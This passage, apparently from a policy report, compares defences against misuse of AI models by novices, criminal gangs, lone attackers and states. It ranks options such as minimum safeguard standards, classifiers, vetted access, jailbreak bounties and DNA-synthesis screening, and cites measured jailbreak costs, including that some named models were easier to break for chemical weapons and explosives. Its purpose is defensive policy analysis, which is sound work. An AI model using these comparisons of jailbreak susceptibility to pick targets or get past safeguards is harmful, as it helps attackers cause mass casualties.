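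The exploit kit market did not recover after browsers became harder to attack, which suggests that this kind of defence can last. Much of the improvement came from browser makers, which protected hundreds of millions of people without requiring them to do anything. Spending on automatic updates, or on patches for software that many small firms use, can have a similar reach.

Checks outside AI have the same advantage for biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous germ and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Clymer and colleagues note that defences like this lower an attack's chance of success or the damage it does, rather than making the model harder to misuse.

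If five groups each have a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is 50,000 deaths. Checks on DNA orders that stop half of the groups would cut that by 25,000, whichever AI model the groups use. A safeguard on one hosted model helps only if the attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. But DNA checks would miss anyone who gets the material another way, and nobody can measure their effect on attacks this rare.

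### Comparing the options

| Defence | Main costs | Evidence | Attackers it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for all hosted models | Small where developers copy known methods | Good for the gap in break costs, none for harm prevented | Novices and others with small budgets |
| Stronger classifiers on the most capable models | Staff, testing and blocked harmless requests | Good for break costs, weak for harm prevented | Anyone who needs the newest abilities |
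| Pausing general release | Lost revenue and lost legitimate use | None yet | Anyone who needs the newest abilities |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Users' time and privacy | No published tests | People without stolen accounts |
| Detection across conversations and accounts | Staff, stored data and customers' trust | Individual cases, but no detection rate | Gangs, states and resellers |
| Jailbreak bounties | Payments and staff to fix what people report | Little public data | Everyone who would have shared the jailbreak |
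| Action against resellers | Investigations, or a few thousand pounds for adverts | Good for booters, none for AI services | Novices and casual customers |
| Faster patching | Testing and interrupted work | Good for which flaws attackers use | Gangs and anyone using known exploits |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Checks by suppliers and delays for scientists | Judgment only | People trying to make biological weapons |

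The ranking below orders defences by how much the next dollar spent on each would reduce risk, so a defence that already works well can rank low. For example, FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of four models. This suggests that even the weakest hosted model is already fairly hard to break for biology, so DNA-synthesis screening, which also covers open-weight models, would probably add more. Grok and Gemini were much easier to break for chemical weapons and explosives, so a minimum standard for hosted models ranks first for those risks.

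| Attackers | Ranking | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices in cybercrime | 1. Minimum standard<br>2. Adverts and action against resellers<br>3. Patching old flaws | Break costs of four models; effect of adverts and takedowns on booters | That AI customers will react as booter customers did |
| Organised criminals | 1. Faster patching<br>2. Detection across accounts<br>3. Action against resellers and payments | Concentration of attacks on few flaws; concentration of spam payments in three banks | How many gangs monitoring catches; the order of the three |
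| Lone political hackers | 1. Patching at likely targets<br>2. Protecting accounts and keys from theft<br>3. Minimum standard | Almost nothing beyond one detailed case | The whole ranking |
| Lone attackers, biological weapons | 1. DNA-synthesis screening<br>2. Stronger classifiers and vetted access on the most capable models<br>3. Pausing release when filters are too weak | Break costs; one trial of novices with 2025 models | Chance of an attempt, and how many each defence would stop |
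| Lone attackers, chemical weapons and explosives | 1. Minimum standard<br>2. Jailbreak bounties with reports to every developer<br>3. Detection across conversations | Break costs of four models | How much a jailbroken model helps, and how many attackers would give up |
| States | 1. Detection across accounts<br>2. Faster patching<br>3. Vetted access | Individual cases of espionage | The whole ranking, except that break costs are tiny next to a state's budget |
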